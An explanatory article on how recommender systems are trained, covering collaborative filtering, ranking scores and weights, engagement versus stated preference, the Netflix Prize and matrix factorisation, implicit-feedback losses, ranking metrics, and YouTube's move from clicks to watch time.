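# What recommender systems are trained to optimise, and how the definition of a good recommendation shapes their effects

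## What kind of learning problem recommendation is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as films, posts, songs or products, for a particular person. Shops, streaming services, news sites and social media platforms use these systems because they have far more items than anyone could look through. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system usually has no query to go on. This is useful for news, for example, because readers cannot search for an event they have not heard of (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*).

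Elaine Rich wrote the first recommender program, Grundy, in 1979. It asked readers a few questions, sorted them into types and suggested books to suit each type. Most later systems work instead from records of what many people liked or did. In the mid-1990s, GroupLens let readers of the discussion network Usenet rate posts with a single keystroke, and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts. GroupLens's designers, like all their successors, could not directly record whether an item was good for the person who received it. Designers therefore pick something they can record, called a proxy, and build the software to predict it or produce more of it.

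### A table with most of its cells empty

The records fit into a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In the example below, four people have rated some of four titles on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Space film | Heist film | Costume drama | Cookery series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | | 1 | |
| Chloe | | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | 1 | | 4 | 5 |

A real table may have millions of rows and columns, and nearly all of it is blank because most people have come across only a tiny share of the items. The task is to fill in the blanks well enough to choose what to show.

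Introductions to machine learning usually divide the field in two. In supervised learning, each input in the training data comes with a known answer, called a label. For example, a program given the size and location of a thousand houses, along with the price each one sold for, can learn to predict the prices of houses that have not yet sold. In unsupervised learning there are no labels, and the program looks for structure in the data, for instance by grouping customers with similar habits.

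The ratings table fits neither description well. Ana agrees with Ben about the space film and gave the heist film a 4, so 4 is a reasonable guess for Ben's rating of the heist film. The heist column holds the label in this case, but it is part of the input when the task is to predict Chloe's rating of the space film. Dev shares Chloe's taste for costume drama and cookery and gave the space film a 1, which suggests that Chloe would also rate it low. Chloe's 2 for the heist film suggests this too, because Ana liked both films. There is no fixed split between training rows and test rows either, since Ana's row supplies evidence about Ben and has a blank of its own. If only one column had gaps, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning.

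The predicted ratings depend on patterns across all the users, which is the unsupervised side of the problem. One common method, matrix factorisation, learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item, then multiplies a user's list by an item's list to predict a rating (Hughes, 2019, lecture slides, Tufts University). But an engineer can still check the predictions against right answers by hiding some of the known ratings.

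Teachers have had trouble classifying recommendation as a learning problem. UBC's course notes *Recommender systems* classify collaborative filtering (prediction from the pattern of ratings across users) as "unsupervised" learning, in quotation marks because the data contain labels but no features. The notes classify content-based recommendation, which predicts ratings from known properties of the items such as genre or language, as supervised learning. *Embedded Ethics*, a machine learning lecture at the University of Toronto (Grosse and Coyne, 2021), describes collaborative filtering as matrix completion, which is probably the most exact name for it.

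In practice platforms combine the two approaches, because each can work where the other fails. A new film has an empty column, so collaborative filtering has no data on it, but content-based filtering can use its genre and cast from the first day.

### One set of records, several training tasks

People rate very little of what they read or watch, so most platforms rely on implicit feedback, which is a record of what people clicked, bought, finished or skipped. Dev's rating of 1 for the space film plainly shows dislike, but a table of purchases would show only whether Dev bought it. If that entry is blank, Dev may have disliked the film, never seen it on offer, or meant to buy it later.

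Engineers can turn the same log into different learning problems. For a supervised task, they take every occasion on which the platform showed an item, describe the user, the item and the context (time of day, device), and add the label 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. The program learns to estimate the probability of a click. This data has no missing cells because it leaves out the items that the platform never showed.

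A self-supervised task needs no separate label. The engineers take Ana's viewing history in order, hide the last title and train the program to predict it from the earlier ones, then hide the title before that, and so on. Language models learn to predict the next word in much the same way. The program learns to predict what people did next, which depends partly on what the previous recommender system showed them.

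The third option is to treat recommendation as a series of decisions. The system observes a context *x*, chooses an item *a* and receives a reward *r*, for example 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing items, that makes the expected reward as large as possible. If each choice stands alone, this is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits: a gambler facing several machines can find out which pays best only by playing them. If one choice affects later ones, as when a bored viewer stops coming back, it is a full reinforcement learning problem, and the quantity to maximise is a sum over time:

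E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. While a supervised model can be wrong about an item without affecting which data it trains on, a policy that is wrong may stop showing the item and so collect no data that could correct the mistake.

### Learning only from what was shown

Suppose a platform has three videos. The true chance of a click is 10% for video A, 20% for B and 30% for C, but the platform does not know this. It shows each video five times. A gets one click, and B and C get none. This can happen by chance, since even C has about a one-in-six chance of getting no clicks in five showings. The platform's estimated click rates are now 20% for A and 0% for B and C.

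A system that always shows the item with the best record so far is exploiting what it has learned. As it keeps showing A, its estimate of A's click rate falls towards the true value of 10% but can never reach zero, so it never shows B or C again. The platform will keep getting about ten clicks per hundred showings.

If the system explores by picking a video at random one time in ten, each video gets at least thirty or so random showings over the next thousand. That is usually enough for C's record to overtake A's. Once the system has settled on C, it gets about 29 clicks per hundred showings, roughly one fewer than if it showed C every time. The continued exploring lets it find out when a fourth video is better still.

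The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay on how platforms rank posts, singles out TikTok for its emphasis on exploration. It also notes that showing people new kinds of content may give them new interests and so change the click rates, a possibility the three-video example leaves out.

Even for items that the platform did show, engagement data needs interpreting. The Knight essay describes a user who engages with the first, third and sixth of ten posts. That pattern partly reflects the user's taste and partly reflects people's tendency to pay more attention to posts near the top. If engineers do not correct for position, they will train the next model partly on the ordering that the last one produced.

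### From a vast catalogue to one list

Stray and colleagues describe the usual stages of recommendation on a large platform. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter cuts a catalogue of perhaps billions of items to between a few hundred and a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate, using dozens or hundreds of facts about the content, the user and the context. A last step compares the top items with one another and adjusts the list.

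The rough filter exists because of the volume of data. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of them, leaves a record of over half a million videos. A program that calculated the match between every user and every post would run millions of times slower than an optimised one. At the scoring stage, most large platforms rely on some measure of how similar users engaged with similar posts. Two users count as similar mainly if they have engaged with the same things. Age, language and location help when a user is new, but matter less as the record of their behaviour grows.

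Scoring itself has two parts. The model first predicts several actions for each candidate: the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, watch it to the end. A formula then combines the predictions into a ranking score, the number by which the system sorts the candidates. Its general form is a weighted sum:

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*u*, *i*) + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ(*u*, *i*) + other signals

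Each *p* is the predicted probability that user *u* takes a certain action on item *i*, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. The other signals can include some that aren't user actions, such as the credibility of a source.

The ranking depends on the weights as well as the predictions. Suppose the model predicts that a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, and that a political argument has a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a reply. If likes and replies each have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.22 and the argument scores 0.15, so the photo ranks first. If the weight on replies rises to 5, the photo scores 0.30 and the argument scores 0.55, so the argument ranks first, even though the model has not been retrained and its predictions are the same.

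The last step deals with problems that appear only in the list as a whole. If a user often engages with one account, each of that account's posts scores well, and together they fill the top of the feed. Platforms apply rules that spread the list across accounts and topics. Partnership on AI argues for scoring whole feeds instead, so that the system could learn what makes a good mix. Scoring lists is more complicated and takes more computing than scoring items one at a time, and almost all working systems still scored individual items when *Beyond Engagement* appeared.

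### Loss, score, metric and goal

When people ask what a recommender system optimises, they may have any of four things in mind.

The training loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and training adjusts the model to make it as small as possible. Click models usually use the log loss. If the model predicts a click with probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p* when the user clicks and −ln(1 − *p*) when the user does not. A prediction of 80% gives a loss of 0.22 if the user clicks and 1.61 if the user doesn't. A low loss means only that the predictions are accurate, and doesn't show whether the platform should be aiming for clicks.

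The platform uses the ranking score to put a value on each action. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) distinguish training from ranking as layers of an "optimization stack". Training optimises accuracy, and ranking then optimises a "value model", which in most feeds is the weighted sum. Ovadya and Thorburn add that accuracy always means accuracy about something measurable. A model can predict watch time very well, but watch time is still a proxy for whether the video entertained anyone.

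The metric by which the company judges the whole system sits above both of these. Engineers who want to change the weights run an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. They then compare the two groups on a figure such as the number of days on which users came back. That figure can't be used directly as a ranking score, because no single post has its own count of return visits.

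The objective a recommender is trained on stands in for benefits to people, such as enjoying themselves, learning something, or being glad afterwards that they spent the time. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how companies translate these benefits into a ranking. Staff choose and name an outcome, define a metric for it, and use the metric to adjust what the system recommends. Part of the intended benefit can be lost at each step.

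Training a recommender directly on the measure used to evaluate it does not reliably produce the best results, even when the measure is purely technical. *New Insights into Metric Optimization for Ranking-based Recommendation* (2021) compared four standard measures of list quality, including reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item. It used each measure both to train systems and to test them, and found that systems trained on the test measure did not necessarily score best on it. The experiments used research datasets, so they do not show how large the effect would be in a live feed.

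The metric also affects incentives inside the company. In *Better Feeds*, an expert report on platform design, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) observe that companies reward product teams for showing short-term gains in usage. They want platforms to disclose separately the data that go into the system, the weights in the value model, and the metrics by which managers judge the teams. They also want experiments that exclude some users from design changes for twelve months or more, since a change that raises clicks this month may have a different effect over a year.

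A change that improves one metric often worsens another. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news service that makes its recommendations more politically varied, after which engagement falls. The staff have to negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss, and may set a "guardrail", a limit on how far later changes can reduce variety. Software can search for the weights that do best on several metrics at once, but someone must first decide how much of one metric to give up for a gain in another.

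### Engagement, revealed preference and stated preference

Platforms have two main sources of evidence about what people want: what they do and what they say.

The first is called engagement. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour that occurs in the normal course of using a platform and that the designers think is correlated with value to the user, the company or a third party. Moehring and colleagues use the word more broadly and also count answers to surveys in the feed. The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing objectives, because it separates clicks and viewing time from what users say on purpose. The broader one makes it easier to see that signals differ in strength. A long comment or a purchase, for example, is better evidence of what someone wants than passive scrolling is.

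Engagement dominates because it supplies feedback on every post, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out. A company may care about next year's revenue or whether users are content with the service, but it has no good way to trace either back to the choice of one post at one moment. Advertising is only part of the explanation. Partnership on AI found that engagement was also central to recommendation at subscription services and at public-interest news organisations, including the BBC, since a system without engagement has no users.

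Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, the idea from economics that people's choices show what they want. Choices are useful evidence because they take time or money, and because people do not always know or admit what they like. But people also click out of habit or because they see nothing better, and they can choose only among the items offered. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as proof that the article was valuable. Partnership on AI attributes clickbait entirely to the difference between what users click on and what they value.

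Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. It can differ from what their behaviour suggests, even for the same item. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with posts the closer these come to breaking the platform's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He called this a natural pattern. Moehring and colleagues dispute that, arguing that a ranking which rewards engagement also encourages people to make such posts. If they are right, people's behaviour on a platform partly reflects the platform's design. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking picked for them.

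How closely readers' declared interests match their clicks depends on the measure. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had declared with the categories they clicked on. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, but shuffled sets of interests still matched 62% of the time. The paper also measured overlap between the full lists, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of three categories with one in common would score 0.2. The readers' average was 0.23, against 0.16 for the shuffled sets. Declared interests therefore carry some real information, mostly about a reader's main subject, but they leave out much of what the reader clicks on. It is not clear that either list is the true record of a reader's interests.

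Asking people what they want has its own problems. People don't open apps to fill in surveys, those who answer differ from those who don't, and too many questions make people stop answering. Settings don't help much either. People who run recommender systems told a Partnership on AI workshop that only one or two percent of their users ever adjust a control. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults arranged news feeds for imagined people with given values. The study found ranking by stated preference to be a promising complement to ranking by engagement. But choosing for an imagined reader removes the temptations of the moment, so the exercise is better evidence of what people approve of than of what they would read.

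Platforms can also pay people to judge items, and Sweden's public broadcaster has its own editors rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan. Such labels are costly, so they are scarce. Survey answers are scarce too, and behavioural records outnumber both by many orders of magnitude. Engineers therefore use the few survey answers they have to train a model that predicts how each user would have answered, and add the prediction to the weighted sum alongside likes and replies. If the user has a 60% chance of rating the holiday photo "worth my time" and a 20% chance of rating the argument that way, giving that answer a weight of 1 raises their scores to 0.90 and 0.75, which puts the photo back on top. The 60% is an estimate based on the minority of users who were willing to answer.

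## The Netflix Prize: good means an accurately predicted rating

Netflix was still mainly a DVD rental company when it opened a public contest in October 2006. Its software, Cinematch, predicted how many stars out of five a customer would give a film. Netflix offered $1 million to the first team whose predictions were at least 10% more accurate than Cinematch's. Star ratings are a form of stated preference, so this objective did not reward clicks or viewing time. But Amatriain, in *Big & Personal*, an account of Netflix's methods from inside the company, calls rating accuracy a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate and quantify than the quality of the recommendations.

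Netflix released about 100 million ratings, which some 500,000 anonymous customers had given to more than 17,000 films. It kept back nearly 3 million others for the teams to predict. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the contest from the point of view of competitors who went on to win it. The measure of accuracy was the root mean squared error (RMSE):

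RMSE = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*r̂* − *r*)² ]

Here *r* is the customer's actual rating, *r̂* is the prediction and *N* is the number of predictions. Suppose a program misses three ratings by 0.7, 0.2 and 1.1 stars. The squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 1.21, their mean is 0.58, and the square root of that is 0.76. The plain average of the three misses is 0.67. RMSE is higher because squaring gives large misses extra weight. The worst prediction accounts for 70% of the sum of the squares.

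Using each film's average rating as the prediction for every user gives a root mean squared error (RMSE) of about 1.05. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored 0.9525, and teams had to reduce that error by 10%, to about 0.857, to win. The public leaderboard used one part of the withheld ratings and the judges used another, which kept teams from winning by tuning their predictions to the leaderboard. The rules, which Jsoftware (2006) reproduced, gave teams at least five years to reach the target.

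The contest took less than three years. On July 26, 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, reached an error of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%, according to the announcement quoted in *$1M Netflix Prize goes to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos* (2009). That lowered the error by just under a tenth of a star. A rival coalition, The Ensemble, finished with the same score, as Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) reported. It lost because it submitted its entry 20 minutes later, according to Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009). When Netflix awarded the prize, it said that more than 40,000 teams from 186 countries had competed.

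### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation was the contest's most popular method. The full version adds terms for generous raters and well-liked films to the product of the user's and the film's lists of numbers:

*r̂*(*u*, *i*) = μ + *b*ᵤ + *b*ᵢ + *p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ

Here μ is the mean of all ratings. The user term *b*ᵤ is how far user *u* tends to rate above or below that mean, and the item term *b*ᵢ is how far film *i*'s ratings tend to fall above or below it. The vector *q*ᵢ contains the film's scores on typically 20 to 100 factors, and *p*ᵤ describes how much the user likes films that score high on each. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

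Koren and colleagues give the example of Joe and *Titanic*. The mean rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film, and Joe is a critical viewer who rates 0.3 below average. Before accounting for Joe's tastes, the estimate is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. Two factors, which happen to correspond to romance and spectacle, can adjust this estimate. If *Titanic* has the vector (1.0, 0.5) and Joe, who dislikes romance and likes spectacle, has (−0.8, 0.4), the dot product is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the prediction falls to 3.3. If Joe gives the film 4 stars, the error is 0.7 and the squared error is 0.49.

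Nobody tells the program what the factors are. Training finds all the numbers at once by making this loss as small as possible:

Σ (*r*ᵤᵢ − μ − *b*ᵤ − *b*ᵢ − *p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ)² + λ(‖*p*ᵤ‖² + ‖*q*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵤ² + *b*ᵢ²)

The sum runs over the known ratings. The first part is the squared error. The second, called regularisation, penalises large numbers. ‖*p*ᵤ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *p*ᵤ, which for Joe is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Without this penalty, a model with 100 factors could reproduce a customer's five ratings perfectly and still predict the sixth badly. Engineers choose λ by trying several values and checking the predictions on ratings left out of training.

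A common way to train the model is to take one rating at a time and move both vectors a little in the direction that reduces the error *e*:

*p*ᵤ ← *p*ᵤ + γ(*e* *q*ᵢ − λ*p*ᵤ)
*q*ᵢ ← *q*ᵢ + γ(*e* *p*ᵤ − λ*q*ᵢ)

With *e* = 0.7, a step size γ of 0.1 and λ = 0.1, Joe's vector moves to (−0.72, 0.43) and *Titanic*'s to (0.93, 0.52). The prediction rises from 3.30 to 3.45, even with the other terms unchanged. The step also slightly changes the model's predictions of Joe's ratings for other films and other people's ratings for *Titanic*, which is how one person's rating affects another's recommendations.

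On the Netflix data, the strongest factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. The next ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. Koren and colleagues made the predictions more accurate still by letting the user and item terms change over time, because films go in and out of fashion and people's standards change. The same mathematics, applied to ratings of fact-checking notes, later became the basis of X's Community Notes.

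### What Netflix put into use

The team that won the first annual Progress Prize, in 2007, improved on Cinematch by 8.43% with a combination of 107 algorithms, and reported spending more than 2,000 hours on the work. Amatriain recounts that Netflix used two of the 107, matrix factorisation (RMSE 0.8914) and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple kind of neural network (RMSE 0.8990). A blend of the two reached 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch, so the other 105 algorithms had added roughly one percentage point. Netflix's engineers still had to adapt the pair to handle 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to take in new ratings as they arrived.

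The final prize-winning entry blended hundreds of models, and Netflix did not put it into use. Its engineers tested some of the new methods and concluded that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of running them. This seems inconsistent with the company's claim, reported by Popular Science, that the 10.06% improvement meant customers were twice as satisfied with its recommendations.

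By then Netflix had also shifted from posting DVDs to streaming. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) explains that when Netflix posted DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched the film. Streaming let the company record what people played, on which device and at what time of day, and which recommendations they passed over. Netflix found better ways to help people choose than recommending titles with high predicted ratings, and came to judge its system by whether subscribers stayed. It could still show the predicted rating next to a title, along with other information.

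Accuracy was also limited because people do not always give the same film the same rating, so even a perfect model of someone's taste would make errors. Researchers call this limit the "magic barrier". Amatriain notes that it was fairly close to the 10% target, which may partly explain why the last small improvements took so much effort.

### The ratings nobody gave

Netflix could test predictions only against ratings that customers had chosen to give. The winning score therefore measures accuracy on films that people had picked and rated, whereas a recommender has to choose among all the films they have not seen. Accuracy would be the same for both groups of films only if the missing ratings were a random sample.

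Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, checked this with listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, in August and September 2006. They first asked people how often they rated the songs they heard, and 94% answered "very often" for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Each participant then rated ten songs drawn at random. Among the 5,400 people who had already rated enough songs for a comparison, four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for songs they had rated in normal use.

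About 1,700 listener-song pairs appeared in both sets of ratings, and the two ratings for each pair mostly agreed. This suggests that the gap came from which songs people rated, not from a change in how they used the scale. LaunchCast caused part of the gap, since it already played songs to suit each listener.

Missing ratings can make the worse of two programs look better. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with an imaginary population of horror lovers and romance lovers. In a smaller version of that example, a horror fan would give 5 stars to each of ten horror films and 1 star to each of ten romances, but has rated only eight of the horror films and one romance. Program A predicts 5 stars for every film. Program B predicts 4 for each horror film and 2 for each romance.

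| | Average miss on the 9 known ratings | Average miss on all 20 films |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Program B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Program A wins on the known ratings although it cannot tell the two genres apart. The remedy that Schnabel and colleagues propose, inverse propensity scoring, divides each error by the probability *P* that the rating would be known:

estimated error = (1 / number of cells) × Σ error / *P*, summed over known ratings

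The fan rated 80% of the horror films and 10% of the romances, so each horror error counts 1.25 times and the single romance error counts ten times, because it also represents the nine romances the fan did not rate. This gives the correct estimate for both programs, (0 + 4 × 10) / 20 = 2.0 for program A and (8 × 1.25 + 1 × 10) / 20 = 1.0 for program B.

Schnabel and colleagues repeated the comparison on a completed table of film ratings, of which they revealed about 5%, mostly high ratings. One set of predictions replaced some 1-star ratings with 5s, and the other replaced the same number of 4-star ratings with 5s. The first set had the larger true average error, 0.102 against 0.026. Measured only on the revealed ratings, it appeared to have the smaller error, 0.011 against 0.173. The corrected estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

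The researchers knew the probabilities in that experiment because they had set them. Engineers also know them when a platform shows some items at random, but have to estimate them when users choose what to watch and rate. Very small probabilities produce huge weights, which make the results unstable, and weighting cannot correct for missing ratings of items that had no chance of being rated. The weights can also be used in training, and *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes how they enter the loss for matrix factorisation.

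### Accurate predictions, poor suggestions

Even with a complete table, RMSE would count an error on a film the user will never be shown as much as an error at the top of the list. Suppose someone would give three films 5, 4 and 1 stars. One program predicts 5, 4 and 2, so its only error is on a film it would not recommend anyway. Another predicts 4.3, 4.7 and 1, which puts the wrong film first, but it has the slightly lower RMSE, 0.57 against 0.58.

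Ranking items in the right order may not be enough either. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, point out that a shop gains little by recommending a product the customer was about to buy, however sure it is that the customer will like it. The shop may even lose a sale, because it could have suggested something the customer had not thought of. Similarly, a system may correctly predict that a film fan will give their favourite film five stars, but the fan does not need a recommender system to find it.

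### From ratings to choices

The loss used in the Netflix Prize does not work for implicit feedback, such as purchase or viewing logs. A model trained only on the recorded purchases or views would have only positive examples, so training must also account for the user-item pairs with no record.

Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, split each cell into a guess about preference and a degree of confidence in that guess. If *r*ᵤᵢ is the number of times that user *u* has watched programme *i*, the preference *p*ᵤᵢ is 1 when *r*ᵤᵢ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence is

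*c*ᵤᵢ = 1 + α*r*ᵤᵢ

and they found that α = 40 worked well. A programme someone has watched twice gets a confidence of 81, and one they have never watched gets 1. With *x*ᵤ as the user's vector and *y*ᵢ as the programme's, the loss is

Σ *c*ᵤᵢ(*p*ᵤᵢ − *x*ᵤ · *y*ᵢ)² + λ(Σ‖*x*ᵤ‖² + Σ‖*y*ᵢ‖²)

where the first sum covers every cell in the table, blanks included. If the model is off by 0.4 on the programme watched twice, the loss grows by 81 × 0.16 = 12.96. The same error on an unwatched programme adds 0.16.

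The team tested the idea on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 television set-top boxes, using a logarithmic version of the confidence formula. They then ranked all of the roughly 17,000 programmes for each household and checked where the programmes it watched the following week fell in the ranking, leaving out any it had already watched. Random ranking would place the average watched programme 50% of the way down the list, and ranking by popularity placed it 16.5% of the way down. The new method, with 100 factors, placed it at 8.6%. Without the confidence weights it was at 10.5%, so the weights accounted for a substantial part of the gain.

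The data also needed corrections that star ratings do not. A television left on for hours adds a long run of programmes to the data that perhaps nobody watched. The team therefore halved the weight of the third programme after a change of channel and cut the weight of the fifth by 99%.

Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, object to training a model to predict 0 for the blanks at all. The blanks are the very items it will later have to rank, and a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly would give every one of them a score of 0. Their alternative, Bayesian personalised ranking, trains on pairs. For a user *u* who chose item *i* and did not choose item *j*, it assumes that *u* prefers *i*, and the training maximises

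Σ ln σ(*x̂*ᵤᵢ − *x̂*ᵤⱼ) − λ‖Θ‖²

Here *x̂* is the model's score for an item, Θ stands for all the model's parameters, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

Suppose Chloe bought a costume drama and not a heist film, and the model scores the drama 1.2 and the heist film 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gives a 73% probability that Chloe prefers the drama, and the loss for this pair is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Adding ten to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores. The method does not predict how many stars Chloe would give either film.

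In Rendle and colleagues' experiments, models trained on pairs ranked items better than the same kinds of model trained in the usual ways. Both this method and confidence weighting still treat a blank as some evidence against an item, even if the user never came across that item.

### Scoring a whole list

When a recommender outputs a ranking, the measure of its success should depend on where the relevant items appear. The simplest such measure is precision at *k*, the share of the first *k* items that are relevant, for example because the user went on to play them. Average precision also takes the order of those items into account. It calculates the precision at each position that holds a relevant item, then averages those values. The two lists below each contain three relevant items out of six.

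| Place | List A | Precision so far | List B | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | relevant | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | | | | |
| 3 | relevant | 1/3 = 0.33 | relevant | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | | | relevant | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | relevant | 2/5 = 0.40 | | |
| 6 | relevant | 3/6 = 0.50 | | |
| **Average precision** | | **0.41** | | **0.81** |

Precision at six is 0.5 for both lists, but average precision is almost twice as high for list B, whose user finds something good immediately. Another common measure, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives relevant items less credit the further down the list they appear, using a logarithmic discount.

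All these figures depend on what counts as relevant. In an offline test, which uses only past data, an item is relevant if the log shows that the user chose it. If a new system ranks an excellent film first but the old system never showed it, the recommendation counts as a mistake.

### The case against accuracy tests, and for them

Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that the field has replaced RMSE with nDCG, precision and recall (the share of all relevant items that make the list) but still optimises on old data. A model that predicts the next click learns to repeat the way people found things before, which may not be the best way. The same criticism applies to pairwise losses, because they treat a small set of clicks as a user's true order of preference, and to reweighting, because it cannot evaluate a good recommendation that the user never had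 a chance to see.

Said and colleagues recall Amatriain's 2011 complaint about using RMSE on star ratings: stars put films in order, but RMSE treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and users may not see those steps as equal.

Jannach and Bauer compare recommender-system researchers to Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary said to have relied too heavily on easily collected numbers during the Vietnam War. They examined 117 papers on recommender systems from two large AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, and over 92% used only offline experiments, as did almost three in four at the field's own conference. Said and colleagues report that 32% of papers about evaluation used a single measure, and that choices such as the random seed can shift results by more than the improvement a paper claims.

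These counts show what researchers measure, but do not by themselves prove that more accurate systems fail to help people. Better evidence comes from comparing offline results with what happens when people use the systems. Jannach and Bauer list several studies, besides Netflix's experience, in which offline results were a poor guide. One reason, according to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, is that an offline test assumes members would have played the same videos whatever the system had shown them. The old algorithm influenced the plays in the log, so a new algorithm that recommends very different titles will rarely match them.

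Still, none of these critics wants to abandon offline tests. Other researchers can repeat them on the same data, and any recommender system still needs to predict what people will find relevant. Said and colleagues would use datasets to learn why a method works, for example by removing its components one at a time, instead of treating a higher score as the result.

Companies test offline mainly because it is fast. Netflix's A/B tests run for two to six months and usually compare five to ten versions, far too few to tune a model with many settings. Offline, its engineers can train 100 versions on data that stops two days ago and check how high each one ranks the videos that members have played since. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt use these results to choose which versions to test on real members, though they find the results less predictive of A/B test outcomes than they would like.

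## YouTube and TikTok: good means time spent watching

Until 2012, YouTube chose which videos to suggest mainly by how many clicks they got. Views surged when its engineers first used machine learning to increase clicks, but Business Insider reports that users often moved quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of YouTube's search and recommendation in early 2011, uses an example in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) to explain the problem with counting clicks. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next suggestion is another fan talking. A system that counts clicks treats each click as a success, even though the viewer hasn't seen any tennis. It therefore rewards clickbait, meaning titles and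 thumbnails that promise something the video does not deliver.

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) compared ranking videos by clicks to recommending television shows by how many people had briefly flipped to the channel. The company began to favour videos that people kept watching. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow, but YouTube kept the change.

The company gave its reasons in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, also from 2012. People were watching 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day, and YouTube wanted more of that time. Longer viewing would also bring in more advertising revenue, and YouTube took it as a sign that viewers were happier, which is an argument from revealed preference.

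YouTube's stated target was the whole viewing session, including videos watched after the suggested one. YouTube told creators that shortening a video so that people watched a larger share of it would not help, and that padding it would not necessarily help either.

### Turning minutes into a training target

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube trained a model to predict watch time. Each training example is an impression, one occasion when YouTube showed a user a video, labelled 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. Logistic regression, the standard method for such labels, estimates the probability *p* of a click by modelling the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 20%, for example, means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

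In an ordinary click model every impression counts equally. Covington and colleagues instead weighted each clicked impression by the time the user spent watching and gave each unclicked one a weight of 1. The loss becomes

−Σ *T*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ (clicked impressions) − Σ ln(1 − *p*ᵢ) (unclicked impressions)

where *T*ᵢ is the watch time. Now take *N* impressions that look identical to the model, so that it must give them all the same *p*. Users clicked on *k* of them and watched for *T* minutes in total. The loss is −*T* ln *p* − (*N* − *k*) ln(1 − *p*). It is smallest where its slope is zero, which means *T*/*p* = (*N* − *k*)/(1 − *p*), or

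*p*/(1 − *p*) = *T*/(*N* − *k*)

YouTube wants to estimate the mean watch time per impression, *T*/*N*, and the learned odds are almost equal to it when clicks are rare. If 1,000 impressions lead to 20 clicks of 5 minutes each, the learned odds are 100/980 = 0.102 and the true mean is 100/1,000 = 0.100 minutes. The odds are therefore a good estimate of watch time, and YouTube can rank videos by them, even though *p* is no longer the probability of a click.

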